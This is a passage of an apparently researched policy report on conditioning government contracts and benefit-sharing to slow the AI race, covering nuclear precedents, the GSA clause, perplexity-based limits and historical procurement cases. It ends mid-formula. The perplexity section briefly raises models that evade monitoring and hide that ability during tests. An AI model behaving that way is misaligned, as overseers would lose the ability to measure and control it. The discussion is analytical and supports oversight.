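Miller (2017) reaches a more reassuring conclusion in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. Of the 17 countries that began seeking nuclear weapons between 1954 and 2009, only five had already started building a power reactor, and only Argentina had one running. Another 28 countries had nuclear energy programmes and never sought weapons. Miller argues that an energy programme attracts inspectors and spies, and gives a country more to lose from sanctions. Most countries with working programmes depended on imports, since there were 31 of them and only 12 countries made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor.

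Miller found no statistically significant link between nuclear energy programmes and weapons programmes, but this doesn't rule one out. The CleanTechnica article *Self-Styled "Pro-Nuclear Environmentalists" In Denial About Connections Between Nuclear Power & Weapons* quotes a finding that countries with an energy programme were more than twice as likely to start a weapons programme in a given year. There have been so few weapons programmes that even a difference this large could be due to chance.

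The conditions attached to the help partly reconcile the two bodies of evidence. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements from 1950 to 2000 and found that suppliers' strategic interests were a much better explanation of who received help than concern about proliferation was. Conditions became stricter after India's nuclear explosion in 1974. From 1978, the United States exported nuclear technology only to countries that accepted inspections at all their nuclear facilities, and the main group of supplier countries adopted the same rule in 1992. Stafford and Trager cite research by Rebecca Davis Gibbons showing that the prospect of civilian help then persuaded some countries to join the treaty. The record therefore supports help with strict conditions more than help in general.

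Strict conditions also require suppliers to act together. A Belfer Center policy brief based on Miller's article warns that the United States loses influence over other countries' nuclear programmes as its share of the market shrinks. The treaty's members also still disagree about its terms. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) reports that their 2026 review conference ended in deadlock over Iran, after similar failures in 2015 and 2022. Six months later, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) found continuing divisions over disarmament, proliferation and peaceful uses.

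The bargain is harder to enforce with AI than with nuclear power. A reactor needs fresh fuel, so a supplier can punish a country that breaks its promise by cutting off deliveries, but a country that has a copy of an AI model can keep using it without the supplier.

### Offering a share of AI's benefits

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., GovAI, 2025) lists three kinds of benefit that a similar bargain for AI could include: resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and a share of the profits. Leading states could offer these only to countries that join safety agreements. These benefits could be substantial for a poor country. In January 2025, a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription cost at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries.

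Dennis and colleagues focus mostly on countries that are not at the frontier. An offer to these countries could discourage new entrants to the race or win support for common safety standards. They suggest that a dominant United States might also offer limited benefits to competing states, to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests would survive, but expect this to be much harder politically.

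Stafford and Trager's argument implies that making such an offer safer can make it less credible. The safest way to share a powerful model is through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers use the model while it stays on the developer's computers. The developer can block dangerous requests and cut off a country that breaks its promises. But it can also cut off a country that has kept its promises, and API access alone doesn't leave that country able to race. Stafford and Trager therefore class API access with payments. The table applies the same reasoning to other benefits.

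| Benefit | Can the leader withdraw it? | Does it help the laggard resume racing? | What it could require of companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| API access | Yes | Very little | Cheaper access abroad, with limits on use |
| Cloud computing | Yes | Only until the leader withdraws it | Checks on what customers are training |
| AI chips | Not easily | Yes | Possibly controls built into the chips |
| Training methods | No | Yes | Giving up trade secrets |
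| Share of profits | Future payments only | Only if it can buy what it needs | A binding promise to pay |

Losing the threat to race matters less for a country that could never compete at the frontier, but it would have to trust the leader to deliver the promised benefits. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that plans around those benefits could end up more vulnerable if the leader withdraws them. The record of foreign aid is not encouraging. Only five of 31 donor countries met the UN's spending target in 2023.

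The leader's bargaining power also depends on what other countries can get elsewhere. Dennis and colleagues note that anyone can download models that are fairly close to the best private ones. A country that can use these models for free has less reason to accept inspections in exchange for something slightly better.

Other researchers have looked for less risky forms of cooperation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) compares areas of safety research partly by how much joint work could advance dangerous capabilities. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews treaty proposals, some of which combine safety rules with shared research or benefits. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, December 2025) proposes a way to widen access to AI while keeping it safe.

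Under such a bargain, developers in a country receiving computing power or other resources might have to accept regular audits, follow safety protocols and report on their work. Developers in the leading country would have to supply the benefits. They might sell access at a discount, enforce limits on its use, or sign a "windfall clause", a promise to give away part of any future profits above a very high threshold.

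The US government doesn't own the models it would be offering, so it would have to require developers to provide access or buy it from them. Buying access would give the government another opportunity to attach safety terms for American developers. For example, it could buy API access for countries that join a safety agreement, but only from developers that meet the same standards. At the prices developers charge private customers, these purchases could also reward them more than the Pentagon's current contracts do, though the extra revenue could help them race.

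## What the conditions can require and how they are measured

A government that buys only from developers that meet its standards can use those standards to restrain the race itself, for example by limiting the computing power a developer may use for training. Other standards, such as a test of the model that an agency is about to buy, mostly affect the product. The government also has to be able to check that developers comply with each term, because a developer that expects to break one unnoticed can sign, collect the benefit and carry on as before.

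### Types of condition

The terms that are easiest to check are often the ones that do least about racing.

| Condition | Effect on racing | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | Indirect, by stopping rivals from catching up through theft | Inspections and simulated attacks |
| Testing before release | Delays the product but not work inside the company | Run the tests independently |
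| Government access to models | Little, unless the government can delay a release | Confirm that the model supplied is the one released |
| Incident reporting | Little | Compare reports with internal logs and staff accounts |
| Spending on safety research | Some, if the resources come out of capability work | Examine accounts and published research |
| Limits on computing power | Direct | Count chips and compare electricity use with training records |
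| Limits on capability | Direct | Test the model, if the parties agree on a measure |

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Protecting them costs money and slows staff down, so it is part of the safety tax. It also preserves the leading developer's advantage, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model a wider gap gives the runner-up less reason to take risks. An inspector can examine access records and hire a team to attempt a break-in. Even if that team fails, a foreign intelligence service with more time and money might still succeed.

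A testing requirement removes the advantage of skipping tests, as long as rivals face it too. But a developer can still use an untested model internally, for instance to write code for the next one. In its blueprint for federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, ARI points to evidence that models can reach dangerous levels of capability inside a company before any release, so its proposed rules would cover internal use as well as sales. A contract meant to reduce racing would also need to cover both.

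Incident reports are harder to check, because a developer that reports nothing may have had no accidents or may have hidden them. ARI would protect whistleblowers by law and let either a report or a whistleblower's disclosure trigger an examination. It would also require confidential quarterly reports on how far AI has automated a developer's own research, with updates on any material change within four business days. These reports could reveal that the race was speeding up months before the public saw a new model, though they would not slow developers down.

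Limits on computing power affect racing directly, and a developer can't easily hide tens of thousands of chips. But the limits become less effective as developers find ways to get more from the same chips. If training methods became twice as efficient every year, a developer held to a fixed amount of computing could, after two years, train a model that would once have needed four times as much. ARI's rules would apply to developers that spend at least $100 million a year on training and have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. ARI calls computing "an imperfect proxy for capability" and wants a regulator to review the threshold regularly.

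An examiner can check whether a developer follows its own published safety policy by comparing the developer's conduct with the text. Deciding whether the policy is good enough requires a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. ARI would eventually let accredited private firms help with the comparison, but would always leave the judgement to the government. A contract that only requires a developer to follow its own policy avoids that judgement, but lets the developer choose how demanding the policy is.

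### Land, testing and eligibility for contracts

In January 2025, President Biden's Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), offered developers the use of federal land. The Defense and Energy Departments each had to look for at least three sites to lease for data centres that could train frontier models. The order's policy called for better cyber, supply-chain and physical security at the laboratories where developers build and store powerful AI, and for more work on evaluating and managing the risks of future models. Developers had to finance the infrastructure themselves, and its construction had to come with new clean electricity. According to the American Public Power Association, the departments were to write obligations into the leases to hold developers accountable.

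Security terms for a data centre can protect every model inside it, including those the government never buys. But they do not slow training, and access to the land could speed it up. The order's stated purpose was to keep the United States ahead of competitors already "racing to take the lead". In that respect it was closer to the unconditional computing subsidies in Jensen and colleagues' model than to an offer designed to reduce racing.

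President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. That was more than two years before the data centres were due to open. The replacement, the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, offers data centre projects loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and promises to buy their output. Its provision on financial support includes no AI safety conditions.

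Testing has so far depended on developers' consent. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, reviews some models under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, as Godoy (2026) reports in *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. Developers that take part get expert testing and good relations with the government, but they can sell to federal agencies without taking part.

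Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, added another voluntary arrangement. According to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), agencies are to develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and models above a set score will count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the models to "trusted partners", which the developers and the government choose together. Those partners get the models before the public does, so the government's access could begin well before a public release.

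The order expressly creates no licensing requirement and does not make developers wait for government approval. Agencies had until August 1, 2026 to design the framework, and it is unclear whether they met the deadline. ARI complains that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria", which suggests that the process has become less voluntary in practice than the order provides, without giving developers clear rules. A classified threshold also makes it hard for a developer to tell whether its rivals face the same treatment, which is the assurance it most needs if it races out of fear.

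On September 29, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies reached a broader agreement on voluntary safety standards. The standards include independent audits and protections against unintended access to systems, and Trump plans a ten-person oversight board, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the standards binding.

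In May 2026, ARI asked the administration to screen new frontier models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons development, and to refuse government contracts to companies whose models failed. The proposal would have applied to companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing to train frontier models, or earn at least $500 million a year from AI products. CAISI would have led the work on mandatory requirements, and Congress would have created a permanent enforcement office in the Commerce Department.

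This is the clearest American proposal for the kind of conditional support in this report's models, though it would mainly make products safer rather than slow the race. A developer could train as fast as it liked, provided that the finished model passed. It might still slow down near the end to fix problems that would make the model fail, but it would gain nothing from making the model safer than the test required. Losing contracts is also a modest threat to a company like Anthropic, which depends little on public customers.

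The European Union's comparable instrument is a set of model clauses that public buyers can add to their contracts for AI. For high-risk systems, the clauses require suppliers to manage risks, keep records, allow human oversight and meet standards of accuracy and cybersecurity. Buyers do not have to use the clauses, which apply to the system being bought, so they have little effect on how quickly a developer trains its next model.

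### The General Services Administration's clause

The most widely applicable American terms now in force come from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other federal agencies. Its clause on large language models became mandatory for new contracts on October 19, 2026. GSA issued it as a "deviation" from its usual regulations, so it could take effect before a formal rulemaking.

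The clause is mainly about data. GSA titled its first draft, in March, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). By June it had changed the title to "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems", according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). The final version applies when an agency buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It does not apply to models that a contractor uses only internally, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

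The final version of the clause passes duties only to subcontractors that handle government data. The June draft had based a subcontractor's duties on its role, such as developing or operating the model, and Nvidia objected that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The clause also protects information that agencies create by using a model, if that information reveals how the government works.

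*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes terms that let the government run automated tests of the model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government" and suspend its use at any time. A contractor has seven days to tell the government about a change that materially weakens the model's safety guardrails or makes its answers less accurate.

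None of these provisions sets a minimum level of safety or restricts how the developer trains its models. A developer with weak guardrails has nothing to report if they stay equally weak, and the right to test for safety does not specify a passing result. The seven-day notice could still help reduce racing, because a developer that loosened its guardrails to match a rival would have to tell a major customer.

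The clause also overrides any of the contractor's policies or terms of service that conflict with it. This could help the government enforce strict terms against a developer, but it could also weaken the developer's own safeguards. Government buyers do not always want more restrictions. The Pentagon, for example, demanded to use Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes" (Burr & Forman, *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*).

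The reactions that Will (2026) collected in *'Hallelujah'* were mostly about political bias. Earlier drafts required contractors to follow "unbiased AI principles", and several critics were relieved that GSA had removed most of this language. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, still did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that the remaining text left officials some room to pressure vendors. The word "safety" is similarly unclear, because the list of tests does not define it.

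### What contracts leave out

GSA could have replaced the vague words with a detailed list of tests, but a list written today would miss dangers nobody has thought of yet. Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not settle what should happen in every case. Contracts for AI safety are bound to be incomplete, because the models change faster than the parties can rewrite the contracts. They also depend on ideas such as "adequate" safety that are hard to define in a way a court could apply.

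The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that when a contract is incomplete, it matters who decides the cases it doesn't cover. GSA's clause gives many of these decisions to the government, which can add "other factors" to its tests and suspend a model at any time. The June draft would have let a suspension last only until the contractor had satisfactorily dealt with the problem.

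This flexibility helps the government respond to unforeseen dangers, but it makes signing less attractive to developers. Suppose a developer must spend 10 to adapt a model for an agency and will be paid 15 if the contract runs its course. If it sees a 40% chance that the agency will suspend the model before paying anything, it expects to receive only 9 and does better to refuse. The government then has to pay more, or limit its own discretion, to meet the participation condition.

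If developers make the decisions instead, they can exploit every gap. A contract could avoid giving either side complete control by stating what happens during a disagreement. ARI suggests, for its proposed federal law, that if the developer and the regulator dispute whether a safeguard is adequate, development or deployment of the model stops until they resolve it. The developer then has a reason to settle quickly, though the rule also lets the regulator make a powerful threat.

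ARI's blueprint also limits emergency powers. An order to halt a dangerous activity would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. With the same limits in a contract, the government could still respond to surprises, and developers would be reassured that it could not stop their work arbitrarily. The parties could also agree to revise the technical standards on fixed dates without renegotiating the payment each time.

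### Paying for what is easy to measure

Even a term that everyone understands can reduce safety if it rewards only part of what matters. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that a strong reward for one easily measured task can leave an employer worse off, because workers neglect their other tasks. Teachers paid according to test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity or clear thinking. An AI developer could similarly prepare its models for the government's tests and neglect dangers that the tests don't cover.

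A small model shows the size of the problem. A developer divides 100 units of effort between t, work that improves its test results, and u, other safety work. Safety is √t + √u, so both kinds of work matter equally and each extra unit helps less than the one before. The developer cares about both but receives a payment that makes test results count 1 + k times as much to it. It therefore maximises

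(1 + k)√t + √u,

which leads it to choose t/u = (1 + k)². The last column of the table gives the increase in total effort that would bring safety back to its original level.

| Size of payment (k) | Work on tests | Other safety work | Safety | Extra effort needed to compensate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 | – |
| 0.5 | 69 | 31 | 13.9 | 4% |
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 | 11% |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 12.6 | 25% |

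The payment improves the developer's test results but makes its models less safe, unless it also leads the developer to do more safety work overall. A developer that was doing very little safety work might respond by doing much more, and then the payment would help. A large reward for passing tests may do more harm than good if the developer was already careful.

Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer should sometimes pay a fixed wage instead of rewarding the measurable task. A government could pay a fixed amount to a developer that met basic terms and let outside evaluators examine its work. It could also draw its tests at random from a large, secret collection, so a developer would have to prepare for many dangers. Both methods rely more on the evaluators' skill and honesty than a simple pass mark does.

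### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

A limit on the pace of development requires a measure of progress. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing they have adequate safeguards. They suggested perplexity as a shared measure, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026).

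Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A tester gives the model a passage that it did not see in training, and records the probability p that it assigns to each successive token (a word or piece of a word). For N tokens, the model's loss is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

and its perplexity is e^L. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower numbers are better.

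OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own unpublished code. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 (perplexity about 2.7) for GPT-3.5, released in 2022, and that models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76 (perplexity about 2.1). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities when the loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70 (perplexity about 2).

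Pachocki wants developers to commit not to cross "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's November 30 post does not state where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that crossed it. A contract would have to specify all three.

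Pretraining loss has an advantage over computing power as a measure, because it falls when a developer finds a more efficient way to pretrain its models, even if the developer uses no extra chips. It can also reveal a change of pace. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate but less than five months at the recent one. A contract that based its limits and review dates on the earlier rate would already be out of date.

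The measured acceleration may be inaccurate. OpenAI has only a small amount of code for the test, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, but considers it possible.

Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan replied to OpenAI on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One drawback is that it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then teach the model to solve problems and write code using reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good outputs. The table, from figures reported in oaoage's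 *Anthropic の研究* (2026), shows how much this later training can matter.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 is far more capable. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, so it would reach a limit first, yet it scores 12 points below o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.

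Kaplan also objects that developers can change their loss without changing what their models can do, by organising the training or formatting the test differently. Comparisons between companies are especially unreliable because each company measures loss on its own code. According to Kaplan, this means that only the slopes of their curves are comparable.

The companies also divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. For example, two models might assign the same probability to a whole passage, with a total loss of 90. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. The second model would seem to have reached Pachocki's window for transformative abilities,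 although it predicts the passage no better than the first.

A tester could correct for this by dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens. An independent body could also test every developer's models on the same secret text. Neither change would answer Kaplan's most important objection, that a limit on pretraining would lead developers to rely more on reinforcement learning. In Kaplan's view, this "may be a more dangerous path". It would be a case of distorted effort, because developers would shift from work that the limit measured to work that it didn't.

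In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a given perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of such models (margin of error 35% to 75%). If the leading private models behave similarly, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress. The effect might be smaller, because developers who could no longer improve pretraining would spend more on other methods. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to private models.

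Halving the pace could still be valuable, and no other single measure is clearly better. Anthropic plans to combine measures of overall capability, of a model's ability to evade monitoring, and of how much AI speeds up AI research. Kaplan also raised the possibility that outside evaluators could work inside the companies, which neither of OpenAI's posts mentions. A combination would be harder to game than perplexity alone, but more measures would give developers more to dispute. A model that was good at evading monitoring might also hide that ability in a test.

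A government could start by using perplexity as a trigger for inspection instead of a fixed ceiling. If a model's perplexity fell below an agreed level, or began to fall much faster, outside evaluators would examine the finished model, including what it had learned through reinforcement learning. A developer could still try to manipulate the measurement, but it would gain less if evaluators could also begin an inspection for other reasons.

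## Whether conditions on public purchases reach private products

Public customers probably bring in less than 2% of Anthropic's revenue. A safety term that covers only government sales therefore leaves almost all of the company's business unchanged. To reduce racing, a purchasing term has to change what a developer sells to everyone else, or how it trains its models.

In other industries, conditions on government purchases have spread to private products. A manufacturer may find it cheaper to build one product that satisfies the government than to run two production lines. Suppliers that learn to meet the government's standard can then offer it to private customers. Legislators can also copy a purchasing standard into a law that binds everyone, as happened with American cars.

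### Safety standards for government cars

In August 1964, the U.S. Congress passed *Public Law 88-515*, which required passenger vehicles bought for federal use to meet safety standards. The General Services Administration (GSA) wrote 17 standards for 1967 models and expanded them to 26 for 1968 models, according to its *Administrator's Annual Report, Fiscal Year 1966* (1966). GSA was a small customer, with 47,857 vehicles in its motor pools, equal to about half of one percent of the cars Americans bought in a single model year.

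Soon afterwards, on September 9, 1966, President Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, according to the University of Delaware Library. The Act gave the new road-safety regulator less than five months to issue its first standards for all new cars, and told it to base them on existing ones. *An Analysis of Industry Responses to Federal Regulations in Safety Requirements* (Bunch and Kubacki, 1978) traced 16 of the first 22 standards wholly or partly to GSA's. The regulator had so little time that its standard for steering columns was a rewrite of GSA's.

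The standards were also easy to accept, since manufacturers had already fitted most of the required features. General Motors, for example, was already putting energy-absorbing steering columns in all its cars. Bunch and Kubacki report that the industry favoured every standard but one, though this is the judgement of a man who had worked for the manufacturers' trade association. Stricter rules met more resistance. In 1970, the regulator proposed raising the speed of the steering-column test from 15 to 20 miles an hour and allowing much less force on the driver's chest. Every manufacturer that responded objected, and the regulator dropped the proposal.

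GAO, the auditing agency of Congress, estimated that safety features introduced in 1966 to 1970 models added about $154 to the cost of a car and may have saved about 28,000 lives by 1974. This is much weaker evidence for the purchasing rule than for the features, because the rule had almost no time to take effect on its own. About 30 states already required front seat belts by the 1966 model year, and the general law arrived at about the same time as the first cars built to GSA's standards. The purchasing rule's clearest contribution was to give the regulator standards to copy.

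The government was less keen to pay for the features it required. Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, complained that the government kept adding safety standards that made cars more expensive, yet insisted on buying cars at its own price. In 1970, the National Transportation Safety Board urged GSA to "again" set higher standards for its own cars than the law required for all cars, so that the regulator could learn from them.

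### The government's airbags

The US government did something similar with airbags in the 1980s, when it bought 5,000 Tempo sedans fitted with them from Ford, the only bidder. The regulator paid an estimated $1,050 extra per car, according to GAO's *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984), which comes to about $5.25 million. At the handover, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole said she hoped the purchase would encourage manufacturers to offer the airbag "to anyone who wants to buy it" (Dole 1985, *Delivery of Ford Airbag Cars*).

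The airbag Tempo was at first a special version for the government. Ford later offered the same system to commercial fleets, as its engineers described in *Supplemental Driver Airbag System*. GSA bought 1,500 more cars in 1987, and the Defense Department bought 300. Roberts (1989), in *Crash Experience of Government Sponsored Air Bag Vehicles Through March 31, 1989*, counted 167 crashes in which an airbag opened in these cars or in police cars with added airbags. None caused a severe or critical injury.

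By then, airbags were becoming more common. Chrysler made them standard on six car lines in 1988, according to Automotive Fleet's *Chrysler Introduces Driver-Side Air Bags* (1988). They had also become cheaper. GAO's *Motor Vehicle Regulations* (1992) reports that the regulator estimated a driver's airbag at $220 and the industry estimated it at about $500.

But the purchase explains at most part of the spread of airbags to private cars. In July 1984, before Ford had delivered any of the government's Tempos, Dole ordered manufacturers to fit all cars with airbags or automatic seat belts by 1989 (Automotive Fleet's *An Estimated 15,000 Saved by Airbags in Last 20 Years*, 2004). Dole's order gave every manufacturer a reason to act. Private demand was also larger than the government's. By early 1988, nearly 300,000 cars in the United States had airbags, and most of them were Mercedes. The government's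 6,800 cars probably helped by showing that airbags worked and giving Ford practice in making them.

### Green buildings in California

The best measurement of how conditions on public purchases spread to private products comes from construction. Some cities require their own new buildings, but not private ones, to meet LEED, a nonprofit's standard for environmentally friendly buildings. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Simcoe and Toffel (2014) used data on 735 Californian cities from 2001 to 2008 to test whether private developers in cities with this requirement then used LEED more.

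Cities with such rules were larger, richer and greener than others, so a simple comparison would be misleading. Simcoe and Toffel therefore compared 26 of them with 180 cities that had similar populations and similar shares of Toyota Priuses, a sign of local enthusiasm for the environment. They also studied neighbouring cities that had no rule of their own, because a city with a rule might give green private projects faster permits but does not control permits in other cities.

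| Effect for each year since the rule began | Cities with a rule | Their neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Cities compared | 26 with 180 | 80 with 291 |
| Extra private buildings registered for LEED | 2.1 | 0.15 |
| Extra professionals accredited in LEED | 9.2 | 0.7 |

The 2.1 extra buildings are an increase of roughly 30% over the average of 7.4 registered per city during the whole period. When Simcoe and Toffel compared trends before and after each rule, the effect in the cities with a rule was positive but no longer statistically significant. It remained significant in neighbouring cities.

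Simcoe and Toffel think the rules broke a deadlock. Architects had little reason to learn LEED until clients wanted it, and clients hesitated to ask for it until enough architects knew it. The rules guaranteed architects LEED work on city buildings. If the rules had mainly made people aware of LEED, the effect should have been larger in greener cities. If they had mainly lowered prices, it should have been larger in small cities, where suppliers face less competition. The effect was not larger in either group of cities.

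Private developers also had a financial reason to seek certification, since certified buildings commanded rents 3% to 5% higher, while the extra design and paperwork for a typical project cost about $30,000, not counting construction. Government is also a big customer, accounting for 26% of American spending on maintenance and repair construction. Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their result where government buys little and private buyers gain little. They counted registrations, which declare an intention to seek certification, and did not measure whether the buildings did less harm to the environment.

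A popular standard can even hold back the best suppliers because, as Simcoe and Toffel note, a purchasing rule with a sharp pass mark may lead firms that would otherwise have done better to settle for just passing.

### Research on recombinant DNA

The car and building rules applied to things the government bought, but the government has also set conditions on how scientists work. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines that set safety precautions for experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms.

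At first the guidelines applied only to research that NIH funded. Other federal agencies then agreed to require the same precautions from the researchers they funded, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). The guidelines also came to cover all recombinant DNA work at any institution that took NIH money for such work, no matter who paid for the experiment.

Private companies without federal funding remained free to refuse. The funding condition was powerful because universities depended on federal grants, which was not true of a company with private investors. The version of the NIH guidelines in the Federal Register (1994) still has a separate section on voluntary compliance, which shows that NIH wanted companies to take part, but it doesn't show how many did.

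### Whether AI safety terms would spread

These precedents suggest that purchasing terms spread to private products when they cost little, when outsiders can see who meets the standard, and when a firm gains nothing by refusing. Car manufacturers had already fitted most of the features, and the law soon applied to their competitors as well. A LEED building has a plaque in the lobby, and its owner can charge higher rents.

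Some AI safety terms are cheap enough for developers to extend to their private products. Testing for dangerous abilities, for example, costs a leading developer little if it does not delay a release. A government that bought only tested models might also break a deadlock like the one among architects, by giving independent evaluators a reason to hire staff and build tests before private customers asked for them. More evaluators would make testing cheaper and faster for every developer, which would reduce the safety tax.

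AI has no standard as visible as LEED, however. GSA's clause lets the government test a model for safety but doesn't define what counts as passing. State contracts are no clearer. *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) analyzed thousands of contracts from California, Florida and Utah and found that 77% of the provisions were boilerplate, 3% concerned cybersecurity and 2.4% concerned fairness and accountability. It recommends standard clauses and a fact sheet from every vendor. States often let others join contracts they have negotiated, so both good and bad clauses could spread quickly between governments.

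The largest difference is that a builder that ignored LEED gave up higher rents, while an AI developer that refuses to delay its model can release it before a careful rival does. Terms that slow development would therefore be the least likely to spread on their own, even though they would do the most to reduce racing.

Copying a purchasing clause into law removes this advantage, at least among developers within the law's jurisdiction. Legislators or regulators in a hurry may again use whatever text is available, so an agency that writes a good safety clause now could influence a later law far more than its budget suggests. But the car regulator copied requirements that manufacturers already largely met. Likewise, a clause that only describes what leading developers do today would not require them to do anything more if it became law.

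### A special version for the government

A separate government version is usually cheaper to make for a software company than for a car manufacturer, because it may need only different settings, filters or servers. OpenAI introduced one, ChatGPT Gov, in January 2025, and Anthropic introduced its Claude Gov models for national security customers that June. Anthropic said that these models refuse less often when handling classified material, so a government version can be looser than the public one as well as stricter.

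Suppose that applying a term to all its products would cost a developer a share t of its private sales S, and that a separate government version would cost F a year. If private customers don't care about the term, the developer applies it everywhere only if

tS < F.

The cost of applying a term to all products must also be less than the developer's profit from selling to the government, or the developer would do better to give up those sales. For Anthropic, $500 million of public revenue at an 11% margin yields a profit of $55 million a year. Its total sales were running at about $67 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, almost all of them private. It would therefore accept a term across all its products only if the term cost less than about 0.08% of sales. If it could instead make a separate version for the government for $10 million a year, the limit would fall to 0.015%.

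How easily a developer can confine a term to one version depends on what the term covers.

| Term | Can a special version satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| Filters, logging and data handling | Yes |
| Security of model weights | Yes, but a thief could steal the same weights from a less secure commercial copy |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Partly, since both versions may share an underlying model, but the developer could fix only one |
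| Share of computing spent on safety research | No, if it covers the whole company |
| Limits on the pace or scale of training | No, if they cover every model |

A contract can make the middle rows more useful by requiring the developer to secure every copy of the weights and to fix any danger in the underlying model before selling it to anyone. There is some precedent for such terms, since the Pentagon's cybersecurity rules apply to contractors' own networks that hold defence information.

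Contract terms that cover the whole company follow the NIH approach. They would need to name the parent company and its affiliates, or a developer could have a small subsidiary sign the contract while the rest of the company carried on training. An ordinary contract might be enough to get a developer to accept outside evaluators across the whole company. To get it to accept a limit on training, the government would have to offer something the developer needs as much as a university needs its grants.

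## Detecting and punishing a breach

A developer that accepts a company-wide limit on training can still break it in secret, keep the payment and pull ahead of rivals that comply. In the example with two developers, a developer gains 16.5 by cheating while its rival is careful. The contract meets the compliance condition only if a developer that cheats can expect to lose at least that much.

### How large the penalty must be

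Let q be the chance that the government discovers and proves a breach, R the payment it can then recover, F any further penalty, and G the developer's gain from cheating. The developer complies if

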